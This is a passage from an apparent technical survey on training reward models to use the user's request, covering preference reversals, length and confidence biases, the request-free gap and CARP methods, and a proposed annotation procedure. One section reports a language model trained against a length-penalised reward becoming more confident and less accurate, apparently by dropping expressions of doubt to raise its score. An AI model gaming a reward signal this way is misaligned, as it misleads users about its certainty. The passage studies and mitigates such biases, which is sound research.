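An average effect can also hide whether a reward model uses the request. For example, a reward model might score the longer answer one point higher when the user wants a tutorial and one point lower when the user wants a single sentence. If both requests are equally common, the average effect of length is zero, the same as for a reward model that ignores length. Anyone using RATE to check request dependence would have to report the effect separately for each kind of request.

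Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting only for their test pairs. In the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote every edited loser and none of the winners, so a reward model could learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's editing. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the winners, without changing their content, would reduce this risk. In CROME, rewritten responses appear among both winners and losers, because improved versions win and spoiled versions lose.

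### When one bias replaces another

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran each setting four times, then tested the resulting language models on open-ended trivia and multiple-choice questions.

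| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the language model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty left both measures roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 95% interval for the lowest trivia score runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

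Lamparth and colleagues offer an explanation that they did not test directly. Other researchers have found that reward models score confident statements higher and can penalize a correct answer for expressing doubt. A language model pushed toward shorter answers can drop its expressions of doubt, which both shortens the answer and raises its score.

This experiment penalized length and did not edit responses, so it is indirect evidence about CROME or the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues, but the same thing could happen there. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their reward models on fixed sets of responses and never trained a language model with them. Srivastava and colleagues did train one, and they measured response length and unnecessary refusals, but not confidence.

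A benchmark can miss the problem because it contains only existing responses. Suppose its winners and losers sound equally confident. A reward model that has started to favour confidence may score as well as before, but a language model trained against that reward model can write responses far more confident than any in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the reward model and the benchmark stay the same, and the outcome depends on which language model the developers train.

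A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases, including CROME, found none with enough evidence to rule out replacement. The survey recommends using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two different language models, and then tracking length, confidence and flattery along with quality.

A correction can also work across requests but fail among responses to the same request. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same request, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same request, so the smaller overall correlation was misleading for that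 use.

### Adding a second request to an edited pair

An edited pair can become a preference reversal if someone writes another request for it. The kettle example needs only one more:

| Request | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? Give me numbered steps I can tick off. | Numbered steps | Paragraph |
| How do I descale a kettle? It's for a newsletter that prints only plain paragraphs. | Paragraph | Numbered steps |

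When the preference between two responses reverses with the request, no feature of the responses alone can determine the winner in both comparisons, even a feature nobody thought to name. This protects against replacing one response-only bias with another on that pair. The requests still need variety, or a reward model may learn to prefer lists whenever the word "steps" appears in the request.

Some edits can't be reversed this way. For example, no ordinary request about the Moon landing makes 1979 the right year. Such edits are still useful because a reward model should penalise a false date under any request. The results for vagueness and jargon also show that a few hundred edits can weaken a known bias. But edits can't guarantee that the model's scores depend on the request, and the responses that a language model writes after training still need to be checked for the weakened bias.

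## Can a change in training replace new data?

Reversals, borrowed responses and edits add comparisons to the training set. A cheaper approach would keep the existing comparisons and change how the reward model learns from them.

A reward model can learn that a preference reverses without training on the same pair of responses twice. Suppose a one-line answer beats a long one when a user wants a quick definition, while in a comparison on another subject, a long lesson beats a one-line answer because the user asked to be taught. No rule based on length alone fits both labels. A large data set may contain thousands of such reversals spread across different comparisons.

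Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe each comparison by the features that affect the preference, such as the type of task and how concise each response is. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. They prove that existing comparisons are enough to work out preferences about new text under three main conditions. Every combination of features must have some chance of appearing, the features must capture everything that matters, and no hidden user trait can influence both what users ask and what they prefer.

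Ordinary comparisons also include people's judgments of answers to the actual request. Mao and colleagues object that responses borrowed from other requests, as in *RRM*, don't match the request and can disturb the preferences people expressed. Ordinary training also teaches some use of requests, since Mistral RM could already follow most stated criteria before it trained on any reversals. On this view, the existing data already show how the better response depends on the request, but shortcuts keep models from learning this fully.

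### Splitting the gap between two scores

Mao and colleagues try to recover that lesson by splitting the gap between the winner's and the loser's scores into two parts. The request-free gap is the winner's lead across many requests, and the request-related gap is the rest of its lead under its own request. These correspond roughly to the differences in g and h.

To find the request-free gap for a pair of responses, they score the pair under its own request and under others sampled from the data set. They then look for a number d that satisfies

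average over requests of σ(gap − d) = 1/2.

Subtracting d from every gap leaves the model favouring neither response on average. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find d by repeatedly testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that must contain the solution.

In the recursion example, the one-sentence definition won over the other explanation because the user asked for one sentence. The gaps below are invented, and a positive gap means the definition is ahead.

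| Request | Gap |
|---|---|
| What is recursion? One sentence, please. | 3 |
| What should I pack for a week in Norway? | −1 |
| Explain loops to a beginner. | −2 |

The model generally prefers the longer tutorial, but the right request reverses that preference. The search below counts the three requests equally and starts with a range from −4 to 4.

| Trial value of d | The three probabilities | Average | Where the search goes next |
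|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.45 | Lower |
| −2 | 0.99, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.74 | Higher |
| −1 | 0.98, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.58 | Higher |
| −0.5 | 0.97, 0.38, 0.18 | 0.51 | Higher |
| −0.25 | 0.96, 0.32, 0.15 | 0.48 | Lower |

It settles at about −0.42. The request-free gap is therefore −0.42, and the request-related gap is 3 − (−0.42) = 3.42.

If the sound answer about boiling an egg leads the garbled one by 3, 2.5 and 2 under three requests, the request-free gap is the average, 2.5, and the request-related gap under the first request is only 0.5. Both winners lead by 3 under their own requests, but most of the sound answer's lead doesn't depend on the request.

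A plain average of the gaps would be simpler, but one extreme score could dominate it. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response scores a million points higher than another under 0.1% of requests and one point lower under the rest. The average gap strongly favors that response, even though it is the worse choice for 99.9% of requests. In the recursion example, raising the first gap from 3 to 30 would move the plain average from 0 to 9, but the searched value only from −0.42 to −0.34.

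The result depends on how much weight the pair's original request gets. If the responses come from a model whose parameters are available, the researchers can weight each request by the probability that it would have produced those two responses. For other data sets, they give the original request a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other requests. With half the weight on the original request, the request-free gap for the recursion pair becomes 0.80 instead of −0.42, so the choice of weight can change even the gap's sign. The egg pair's gap would still be much larger, at about 2.6, and training only requires distinguishing small gaps from large ones.

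### Training on small request-free gaps first

During training, the method draws a comparison and computes its request-free gap with the current reward model. If the gap is below a threshold, the comparison joins the next batch. Otherwise it goes back into the pool and may qualify later, though the number of returns is limited. When the batch is full, the model trains on it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

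The threshold moves as the model changes. After each batch, an algorithm sorts the gaps from that batch into a low group and a high group, and the threshold moves part of the way towards the boundary between them. If the threshold is 0.5, the boundary is 1.5, and the old threshold has 90% of the weight, the new threshold is 0.6. In the examples above, the method would train on the recursion pair and postpone the egg pair.

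Postponing the egg pair loses little at that point, because a comparison with a gap of 3 in the right direction influences training only about a tenth as much as one with a gap of 0. Comparisons with a negative request-free gap come first. They include cases where the model would normally prefer the losing response, such as the one-word winners that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorise.

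Mao and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons from a public collection, starting from Llama-3 8B. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench as a fraction, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| RRM | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Small request-free gaps first | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

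With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the averages were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. Best-of-N selection also improved. When reward models trained on SHP chose among 32 candidates, the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval-2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new method.

The team chose the best-performing settings for its own method, which may slightly overstate its performance. In a check on SHP, four settings gave averages between 0.70 and 0.72, all above RRM's 0.67, so the choice doesn't explain the advantage.

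In a smaller experiment, the team selected SHP comparisons so that the longer response won 80% of the time, then trained a one-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method. Chat and Safety scores each rose by almost nine points, but Chat Hard rose by only about one. As the ordinary model learned to favour longer responses, the request-free gaps became smaller for comparisons with a shorter winner, so the method trained on those comparisons more often.

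That experiment shows that the method weakens a length shortcut. It is less direct evidence that the model learned to use requests, because a scorer that judged quality well without seeing the request would also do better on many RewardBench comparisons. A test such as RMGAP, where a response-only scorer can't beat chance, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The method also assumes that the two parts of the score add together, which Mao and colleagues call its main limitation. They don't use the request-related part as a score because the estimate may be inaccurate. In a simulation where the two parts were multiplied instead, most comparisons with a shorter winner still had smaller request-free gaps, so the ordering remained useful.

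### Guessing the request from the response

Another way to change training is to add a measure of how well each response reflects its request. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues) does this with a method called CARP, which uses the decoder that recovers a request from a response.

One network turns a response into a short list of active features, and a decoder uses these to predict the numbers that represent the request inside Llama-3-8B. The decoder was trained on 20,000 requests with four responses each, three of them newly generated by language models. Features that all four responses share are likely to come from the request, while flattery or padding varies from one response to another.

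Let s be the decoder's squared error, so a low value means that the response clearly reflects its request. CARP changes the loss on a comparison to

−log σ(gap + k(s_winner − s_loser)),

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the winner leads by 1. Ordinary training pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If the winner reflects the request better and the added term is −1, the force rises to 0.50. If the loser reflects it better and the term is +1, the force falls to 0.12.

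The published settings are much more extreme than this example. For the larger model, k is 64,000, so a difference of 0.001 between the two errors shifts the gap by 64. The researchers ignore the signal when the winner's error exceeds the loser's by more than 0.005, which affects about 7% of comparisons, so differences of a few thousandths are probably common. The adjustment applies only in the second of two passes through the data. CARP therefore probably works as a filter that focuses the second pass on comparisons whose winner reflects the request more clearly.

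Lu and colleagues trained on 70,000 comparisons. These are the RewardBench results, in percent, for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Every test comparison counts equally toward the overall figure.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

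Most of the improvement from 83.22% to 86.83% comes from Reasoning, which has many test comparisons. If the four parts count equally, accuracy rises from 83.09% to 85.42%. With two billion parameters, CARP reached 74.54% overall, above ordinary training at 72.46% but below RRM at 75.51%. The team picked k by its RewardBench score, but accuracy rose steadily as k increased, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

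Another test paired a long, on-topic answer with a long answer that drifted off topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic answer half the time, and CARP chose it 64.2% of the time. In best-of-8 selection the gain was small, from 48.31% to 49.94% on the length-adjusted measure.

CARP can't teach a reward model every way to use the request, because its decoder is near chance at telling winners from losers. Lu and colleagues also prove that, in the ideal case, their training gives the ordinary score minus k times the decoder's error, which adds a fixed preference for responses that reveal their request. The definition and the tutorial are both clearly about recursion, so this preference contributes little to the choice between them.

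The baselines in both papers were also modest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports reward models scoring above 93% on RewardBench, compared with 82% and 87% for the best models in these two papers. A method that repairs a weak reward model may improve a strong one less.

### Some qualities are good under most requests

The main objection to suppressing the part of a score that doesn't depend on the request is that much of it is justified. True statements, clear sentences and harmless advice are better than their opposites for almost any user. If that part were removed entirely, the model would give the right and wrong years for the Moon landing the same average score across requests.

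Mao and colleagues call a large request-free gap "prejudice" and want to keep it small. That description fits a preference for length but not one for accuracy. Their results are better than this aim would suggest, since Safety and Reasoning improved most. The method postpones comparisons but doesn't penalise request-free quality, and the model can learn that a false date is bad before the comparison is postponed.

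The objection applies more directly to CARP. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal. "I can't help with that" would fit thousands of requests, so the decoder can't tell which one prompted it, while a harmful answer reveals the request clearly. CARP's signal therefore favours the harmful answer, so the researchers switch it off when the winner's error is much higher than the loser's. On the two-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 83.24% on Safety and CARP scored 79.05%. Setting the cut-off so high that it hardly ever applied lowered CARP's score to 65.68%.

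The same refusal can be right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one, such as how to descale a kettle. Because its text doesn't show which request it answers, a training signal based on recovering the request from the response can't distinguish a good refusal from a bad one. Comparisons collected under both dangerous and harmless requests can make that distinction.

Suppressing a response-only feature can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing how they scored a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link the newer models' bias to training data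 that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

### How many reversals should the training data contain?

Reversals also discourage preferences that don't depend on the request, so training only on reversals could have the same drawback. A simple calculation shows how much room a mixed training set leaves for these preferences.

If one kind of response always wins in ordinary comparisons but wins only half the time in reversals, a scorer that sees only the responses can be right in at most 1 − q/2 of cases, where q is the share of comparisons that belong to reversals. The best gap between its scores for the two kinds of response is log((2 − q)/q).

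| Share in reversals | Best response-only accuracy | Best response-only gap | Lowest response-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 85% | 1.73 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

A model that uses the request perfectly can bring the loss close to zero in every row, so the last column also shows how much a model can gain by using the request. With 30% reversals, that gain is already about three fifths of its maximum, and a response-only scorer would still score the usual winner clearly higher. Raising reversals from 50% to 100% adds little incentive to use the request but completely removes that difference in scores.

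The calculation assumes that the same quality decides both kinds of comparison. If both responses in a reversal are accurate and clear, as in RPR, training on the pair neither strengthens nor weakens the model's preference for accuracy. How good the responses are may therefore matter more than the exact share.

The available experiments fit that reading but don't settle it. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on data that was about 60% RPR, and accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, accuracy fell when length reversals made up half the data, but training first on small request-free gaps recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

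Neither team varied the share of reversals while keeping everything else fixed. A direct test would use the same number of comparisons each time, with reversals making up 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of them, and measure use of the request separately from general quality. Until someone runs that test, a mixture with at least as many ordinary comparisons as reversals seems a sensible starting point, since it keeps most of the incentive to use the request and still provides evidence about quality.

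### What different weights cannot add

Training on some comparisons more often than others effectively gives them more weight. This can correct an imbalance, but it can't settle a question if the data don't contain enough information to answer it.

Suppose length matters only in the comparisons from people who wanted a summary, and the shorter response always won those. One scorer always gives the shorter response a higher score. Another does so for summaries but gives the longer response a higher score for stories. If the two scorers assign the same score gap as each other on each comparison in the data, they also have the same loss on each one. Their total losses then stay equal however the comparisons are weighted, so reweighting can't favour the scorer that uses the request.

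*RRM* proves a related result for the case where a response-only feature is perfectly correlated with the real reason for a preference, so ordinary training can't determine which of them caused the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of professional topics that always receive formal answers. No comparison in such data shows whether a professional user would have preferred an informal answer.

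A language model's earlier training may still lead it to the right rule, since that training included many stories and summaries. That probably explains why ordinary reward models can follow a plainly stated criterion. But the model then relies on its earlier training, and the preference data can't correct the rule if it is wrong.

When exceptions exist but are rare, weighting becomes expensive. If a share m of comparisons goes against a shortcut, giving both sides equal total weight leaves data worth about

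4m(1 − m)

of its original size, by the standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. With 20% exceptions, as in the length-biased test, 100,000 comparisons are worth about 64,000. With 1% exceptions, they are worth about 4,000.

Label errors make rare exceptions even harder to use, because a mislabelled comparison also looks like an exception. If labels are right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors, and 20% of comparisons are true exceptions, about 57% of the apparent exceptions are real. If only 1% of comparisons are true exceptions, that share falls to 5%. In the egg example, a wrong label would make the garbled answer the winner with a request-free gap of −2.5, so that comparison would be among the first the method trains on.

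In ordinary data, it may also be hard to tell the effect of the request from the effect of who wrote it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and also like technical answers. The data then can't show whether a specialised question calls for jargon or experts prefer jargon in general. Assigning requests to judges at random would separate these explanations, but reweighting the examples can do so only if the data record who the experts are.

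Some of these training methods still need new text. CARP used about 60,000 generated responses to train its decoder. DynaCF, the weighting method from Liu and colleagues, needs edited responses, and comparisons without a valid edit keep their original weight.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides a little evidence on how new labels compare with further use of old ones. It started with a reward model that had been trained on helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0% on RewardBench. More training on the same data, rearranged as comparisons, gave 92.9%, while training on new preference labels gave 93.7%. The difference is small, and the new labels weren't designed to depend more on the request.

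Weighting is therefore worth trying first when a data set already contains many scattered reversals, because it needs no new judgments. It can't supply reversals the data lacks, but the request-free gap could help show where they are missing. If two sound responses keep the same large gap under every sampled request, someone could write a request for which the usual loser is the better answer.

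## How would human annotators collect such comparisons?

A person needs two good responses before writing a request under which the usual loser wins, and other people then have to confirm that the request works. Researchers have tried most parts of this job separately. For example, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected people's choices among language model responses that were generated to differ from one another. Their data set, Community Alignment, is the source of the Community comparisons in the memorisation study by Verhoeven and colleagues.

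The procedure below combines these parts and adds some others. As a whole it is a proposal, with no results of its own.

| Step | Closest precedent | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two competent responses that suit different users | Zhang and colleagues had one model write varied responses | People check both responses for errors first |
| Write a second request that reverses the choice | Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo | A person writes the request and records the reason |
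| Label both comparisons blind | Kaushik and colleagues used separate verifiers | "Tie" and "unclear" are allowed, and no labeller sees both requests |
| Judge the responses without the request | Pitis and colleagues ran this test on models | People do it too |
| Paraphrase each request | Zhou and Li used a language model | A person writes the paraphrase, and others label it |
| Keep related comparisons in one data split | Pitis and colleagues let no request appear in both training and test data | The rule also covers paraphrases and writers |

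### Finding two good responses

Suppose that someone writes, "It's April and my lease is up in October. What can I grow to cover a bare fence?" A language model gives two responses:

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Beans | Sow runner beans at the foot of the fence in late spring and give them netting to climb. By August you'll have a wall of leaves and red flowers, plus beans to pick. The first frost kills them, so you'll clear the netting in autumn. |
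| Hydrangea | Plant a climbing hydrangea about half a metre from the fence and water it well. It barely grows for the first two or three years, then clings to the wood by itself and gives you a permanent screen with white flowers every summer. Prune it after flowering. |

The response recommending beans wins because the hydrangea would hardly have grown by the time the tenant left. But both responses give sound advice, are about equally long, and don't use lists. They differ mainly in how soon the plants provide cover and how long it lasts, and either could suit some users.

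Sampling a model twice often won't produce such a pair. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 language models and checked which values the responses reflected. When they sampled four responses independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that leaned toward traditional values such as religious belief. When they instead asked a model to write all four at once and "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The share of sets with a response that stressed economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

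In their example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model never offers a reply that draws on faith, no annotator can choose it. For reversals, the instruction could ask for answers that suit people in different situations, which would cover both the fence example and the loss example.

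Having one model write both responses also prevents a reward model from relying on which model's style people like. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM can learn to do this. Theirs did noticeably worse when both responses came from the same model, even on comparisons they had trained on. HelpSteer3 has the same weakness, since Wang and colleagues always paired responses from two different models. Community Alignment mostly avoids it, but in the first turn of each conversation the model wrote three of the four responses together, with an instruction to vary them, and the fourth by default, without that instruction. If people tended to like or dislike the default response, a reward model could learn to recognise it.

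Before anyone writes a second request, someone should check that both responses are correct. In an example from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Under the guidelines, the first response wins because the user mainly wanted to know who won. If the user had asked when and where the final took place, the second response would win, which makes this a preference reversal. But each winning response contains a false statement, so a reward model trained on the pair would learn not to penalize errors that the user hadn't asked about.

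Existing data sets could supply some of the pairs. Community Alignment has 2,582 requests for which at least ten people judged the same responses. Where their choices split, the responses probably suit different people. Annotators also explained their choices in writing for 44% of all comparisons in the data set. One annotator preferred a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". A writer could turn a reason like this into a request from a parent who is worried about comparisons with other children.

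Wang and colleagues removed comparisons with large disagreements because these suggested that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. That makes sense for a dataset with one request per pair of responses, but the discarded comparisons might be the best place to start looking for reversals.

### Writing the request that changes the winner

The writer receives the tenant's request and both responses, and has to invent a different user for whom the hydrangea is the better answer. Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo five requirements that would also work for human writers with little change. The question must be one that somebody might send, and it must make sense without outside material. Each response must be clearly better than the other in one of the two contexts. A fair number of people should plausibly hold each preference, and both responses must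 be high quality.

A human writer would need two more rules. The new request shouldn't reuse a distinctive word from either response, and before anyone labels the comparison, the writer has to record why the winner changes.

The writer's first attempt is "It's April and we've just moved in. What can I grow to cover a bare fence?" The recorded reason is that new homeowners will stay for years, so the hydrangea is worth the wait. But the request doesn't say that they own the house or will stay. People who have just moved in might also want privacy from the neighbours this summer.

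In this invented case, the three labellers disagree. One chooses the hydrangea, one chooses the beans, and one marks the comparison as unclear. The writer then adds, "We want something permanent." All three labellers now choose the hydrangea, but the word "permanent" also appears in that response and not in the other. A reward model could get the comparison right by matching the word. The third version avoids the problem:

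| Draft of the second request | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It's April and we've just moved in. | Hydrangea 1, beans 1, unclear 1 | Rewrite: the deciding fact is missing |
| It's April, we've just moved in and we want something permanent. | Hydrangea 3 | Rewrite: one word gives the answer away |
| It's April, we've just bought the house, and I never want to do this job twice. | Hydrangea 3 | Keep |

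Each draft ends with the same question about the fence. Each also includes "It's April", so that the tenant's and homeowner's requests don't differ in season.

For some pairs, no writer will find a believable person who would want the other response. Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of revised film reviews, but for 60 of their 2,500 reviews they could not accept any revision, and reversing a review is easier than finding such a person. Writers should be free to give up on a pair, because a forced request is likely to give a strained or unclear comparison.

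### Labelling without knowing the intended winner

Three labellers see each request with the two responses in random order. They don't know which response the writer intended to win. Nobody labels both requests, because a labeller who had just chosen the beans for the tenant could guess that the homeowner's request was written to reverse the answer.

Labellers can choose either response, or mark the comparison as "tie", "unclear" or "neither is acceptable". "Tie" means that this particular user would be equally happy with both. "Unclear" means that the choice depends on something the request leaves out. An unclear comparison needs the missing fact added to the request, while a tie needs a different request or a different pair of responses.

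Three existing collections handle these choices differently:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requests | Participants | Researchers and participants | Logs of real chatbot use |
| Responses shown | Usually up to four at first, then two | Four | Two |
| People judging each comparison | One | Usually not stated, but at least ten for 2,582 requests | Three to five |
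| Written reasons | After the conversation | With 44% of comparisons | With every judgment, in 10 to 50 words |

In PRISM, and in much of Community Alignment, the person who chooses between the responses also wrote the request. Their choice may depend on something they wanted but didn't write down, which the reward model would never see. A labeller who sees only the written request is a better test of whether it contains the information needed to choose. HelpSteer3's annotators had only the written request, but they judged each pair of responses under just one request.

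HelpSteer3 also had no option for a tie, and its instructions were to "slightly prefer the shorter one" when two responses seemed equal. This rule makes length a shortcut for predicting the winner. If 10% of comparisons are true ties, annotators always follow the rule, and length makes no difference otherwise, the shorter response wins 55% of the time. Annotators who follow the rule will also agree with each other on ties, so checking their agreement won't reveal the problem.

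HelpSteer3's "Neither response is valid" option is also worth copying. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if even one annotator chose it. In a reversal, this would catch responses that passed the first check but have a serious fault.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines also required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. That may be a sensible precaution, but the right answer in these areas often depends on who is asking, so a collection of reversals with the same rule would miss some of the most useful cases.

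Labellers should give a short reason for each choice. Suppose all three choose the beans for the tenant, but two explain that beans are cheaper than a hydrangea. The label matches the writer's intention, but those two labellers' reason would apply to the homeowner too. Zhang and colleagues had people audit their annotators' explanations, and used a training phase and attention tests. A good attention test here would be an easy comparison that only the request can decide, such as the one about RAM and ROM.

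### How often will both labels be right?

A reversal is useful only if both of its labels are correct. Suppose each labeller is right with probability p, independently of the others. At least two of the three are then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. The probability that the majority is right on both halves is 0.972 × 0.972, or about 0.945. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies, including the 84% estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors. It leaves out ties and unclear votes.

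| Each labeller is right | Majority of three is right | Both halves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| 84% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

With only one labeller per request at 90% accuracy, both halves of a reversal would be labelled correctly just 81% of the time. If three labellers with the same accuracy all had to agree, only about one in 730 of the labels kept would be wrong, but they would agree on only 73% of comparisons and on both halves of only 53% of reversals. The reversals kept would also tend to be the easy ones.

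The calculation is optimistic because labellers often make the same mistake. Suppose they are 90% accurate because everyone misreads the same tenth of the requests. The majority is then right 90% of the time and both halves are right 81% of the time, however many people vote. Extra labellers help with carelessness but not with a misleading request. The written reasons are more useful there, since they can show that labellers understood the user differently from the writer.

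Collectors should also measure agreement between annotators before they filter anything. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, where 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after dropping outlying judgments and the comparisons with the most disagreement, and they name this filtering as one reason the figure is high. The figure describes the published data well, but it doesn't show how often two annotators agreed before the filtering.

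### Repairing vague requests

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in preference data by having GPT-4o rewrite requests that tended to produce poor responses. One such request was "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" It came with no context, and the two responses gave different lengths, 2 cm and 2.5 cm, so no annotator could say which was better. The rewritten request asked for the typical length of needles that vets use in monkeys' ears and for the purpose of the procedure.

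The language model first writes two responses to each request. If a reward model scores either one below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the request from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format. It explains each rating, then uses the explanations to rewrite the request. The language model writes two responses to the new request, and the cycle can repeat. In the main experiment, roughly 30% of the requests had a response that scored below the threshold.

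Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the refined data raised its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval from 11.9% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing the requests instead gave 9.8%, so diagnosing what was wrong seems to matter. But the same reward model selected the weak requests and labelled the responses. With labels from a different reward model, the gain was smaller, from 11.7% to 13.9%. Lee and colleagues tested the language models trained on the data, so their results don't show whether a reward model would make better use of requests.

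Their list of qualities would help a writer whose request came back as unclear. "We've just moved in" is clear English but incomplete, because it leaves out how long the family will stay. Refinement settles on one meaning for a vague request. For example, GPT-4o changed "Create a sentence using five synonyms" into a request for five synonyms of "happy", although the user could have had any word in mind. A reversal needs two meanings, and in the fence example "we've just moved in" could become either the tenant's request or the homeowner's. A vague request that divides the labellers can therefore be a good starting point for two clear ones.

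The two responses also have to stay the same when the request changes. Lee and colleagues generated new responses after every rewrite, which makes sense when the goal is better answers. But for a reversal, the reward model has to be trained on the same two texts, with each winning under one request and losing under the other.

### Asking people to judge the responses alone

A separate group of ten people sees the bean and hydrangea responses without either request. Each person must pick the better response, even if only by guessing, and write down what they think the user asked.

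The useful result is how the ten votes divide, since their accuracy always averages 50% over a complete reversal. If six people choose the hydrangea response and four the beans response, the two are probably of similar quality. If nine choose the hydrangea response, the beans response may have a flaw that the earlier check missed.

Eight or more votes for either response would be a reasonable signal to review the pair. If people were evenly divided, this would happen by chance in about 11% of pairs, so it shouldn't lead to automatic rejection. Some good pairs will also be lopsided. For example, most people may prefer a lasting plant when they know nothing about the user, and the tenant's request is valuable because it overrides that preference.

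The guesses about the request can also reveal unwanted hints in a response. Most people should guess that someone wanted to cover a fence. If several guess that the user was a tenant, the response about beans must contain a hint, such as a remark about leaving nothing behind for the landlord. A reward model could then match the hint to the word "lease" without working out why a tenant would want beans.

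Collectors could use a group of human annotators to learn which pairs are lopsided and why. The near-chance averages that Pitis and colleagues report for models can't show either.

### Rewording a request without changing the answer

The second request changes which response wins, but a paraphrase should not. If a reward model scores the beans higher for the tenant's request but the hydrangea higher when that request is reworded, its scores probably depended on particular words.

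| User | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | It's April and my lease is up in October. What can I grow to cover a bare fence? | There's an ugly fence at my rented place, which I leave in October. Which plants would hide it? It's April now. |
| Homeowner | It's April, we've just bought the house, and I never want to do this job twice. What can I grow to cover a bare fence? | We own this place now, and I'd like to deal with its ugly fence once and for all. Which plants would hide it? It's April. |

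New labellers judge the paraphrases in the same way as the originals. Three people judge each request, which gives 12 votes for the family of four comparisons, in addition to the ten judgments made without a request.

Some bad paraphrases don't change the votes. If the tenant's paraphrase asked for cover "as fast as possible", the beans would still win, but the request would include the criterion that the original left the reader to infer. Someone therefore has to compare the two wordings directly.

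Lee and colleagues used a check that would suit this purpose. They had three people compare each of 60 requests before and after refinement and judge whether the intent was the same, slightly different or very different. The verdict was the same intent for 66.7% of the requests, a minor shift for 21.7% and a major shift for 8.3%, and the remaining 3.3% were tied. In one major shift, a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction about holding a knife safely. Minor shifts are acceptable when the goal is to improve a request, but a paraphrase should pass only if its intent is judged the same.

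Paraphrases also allow a stricter score, in which a model passes a family only if it chooses correctly under all four requests. Guessing at random on each comparison would pass one family in 16 on average. Even leading reward models often changed their rankings when RMGAP reworded a request, so this stricter score would probably separate models that have similar ordinary accuracy.

### Looking for shortcuts in the finished set

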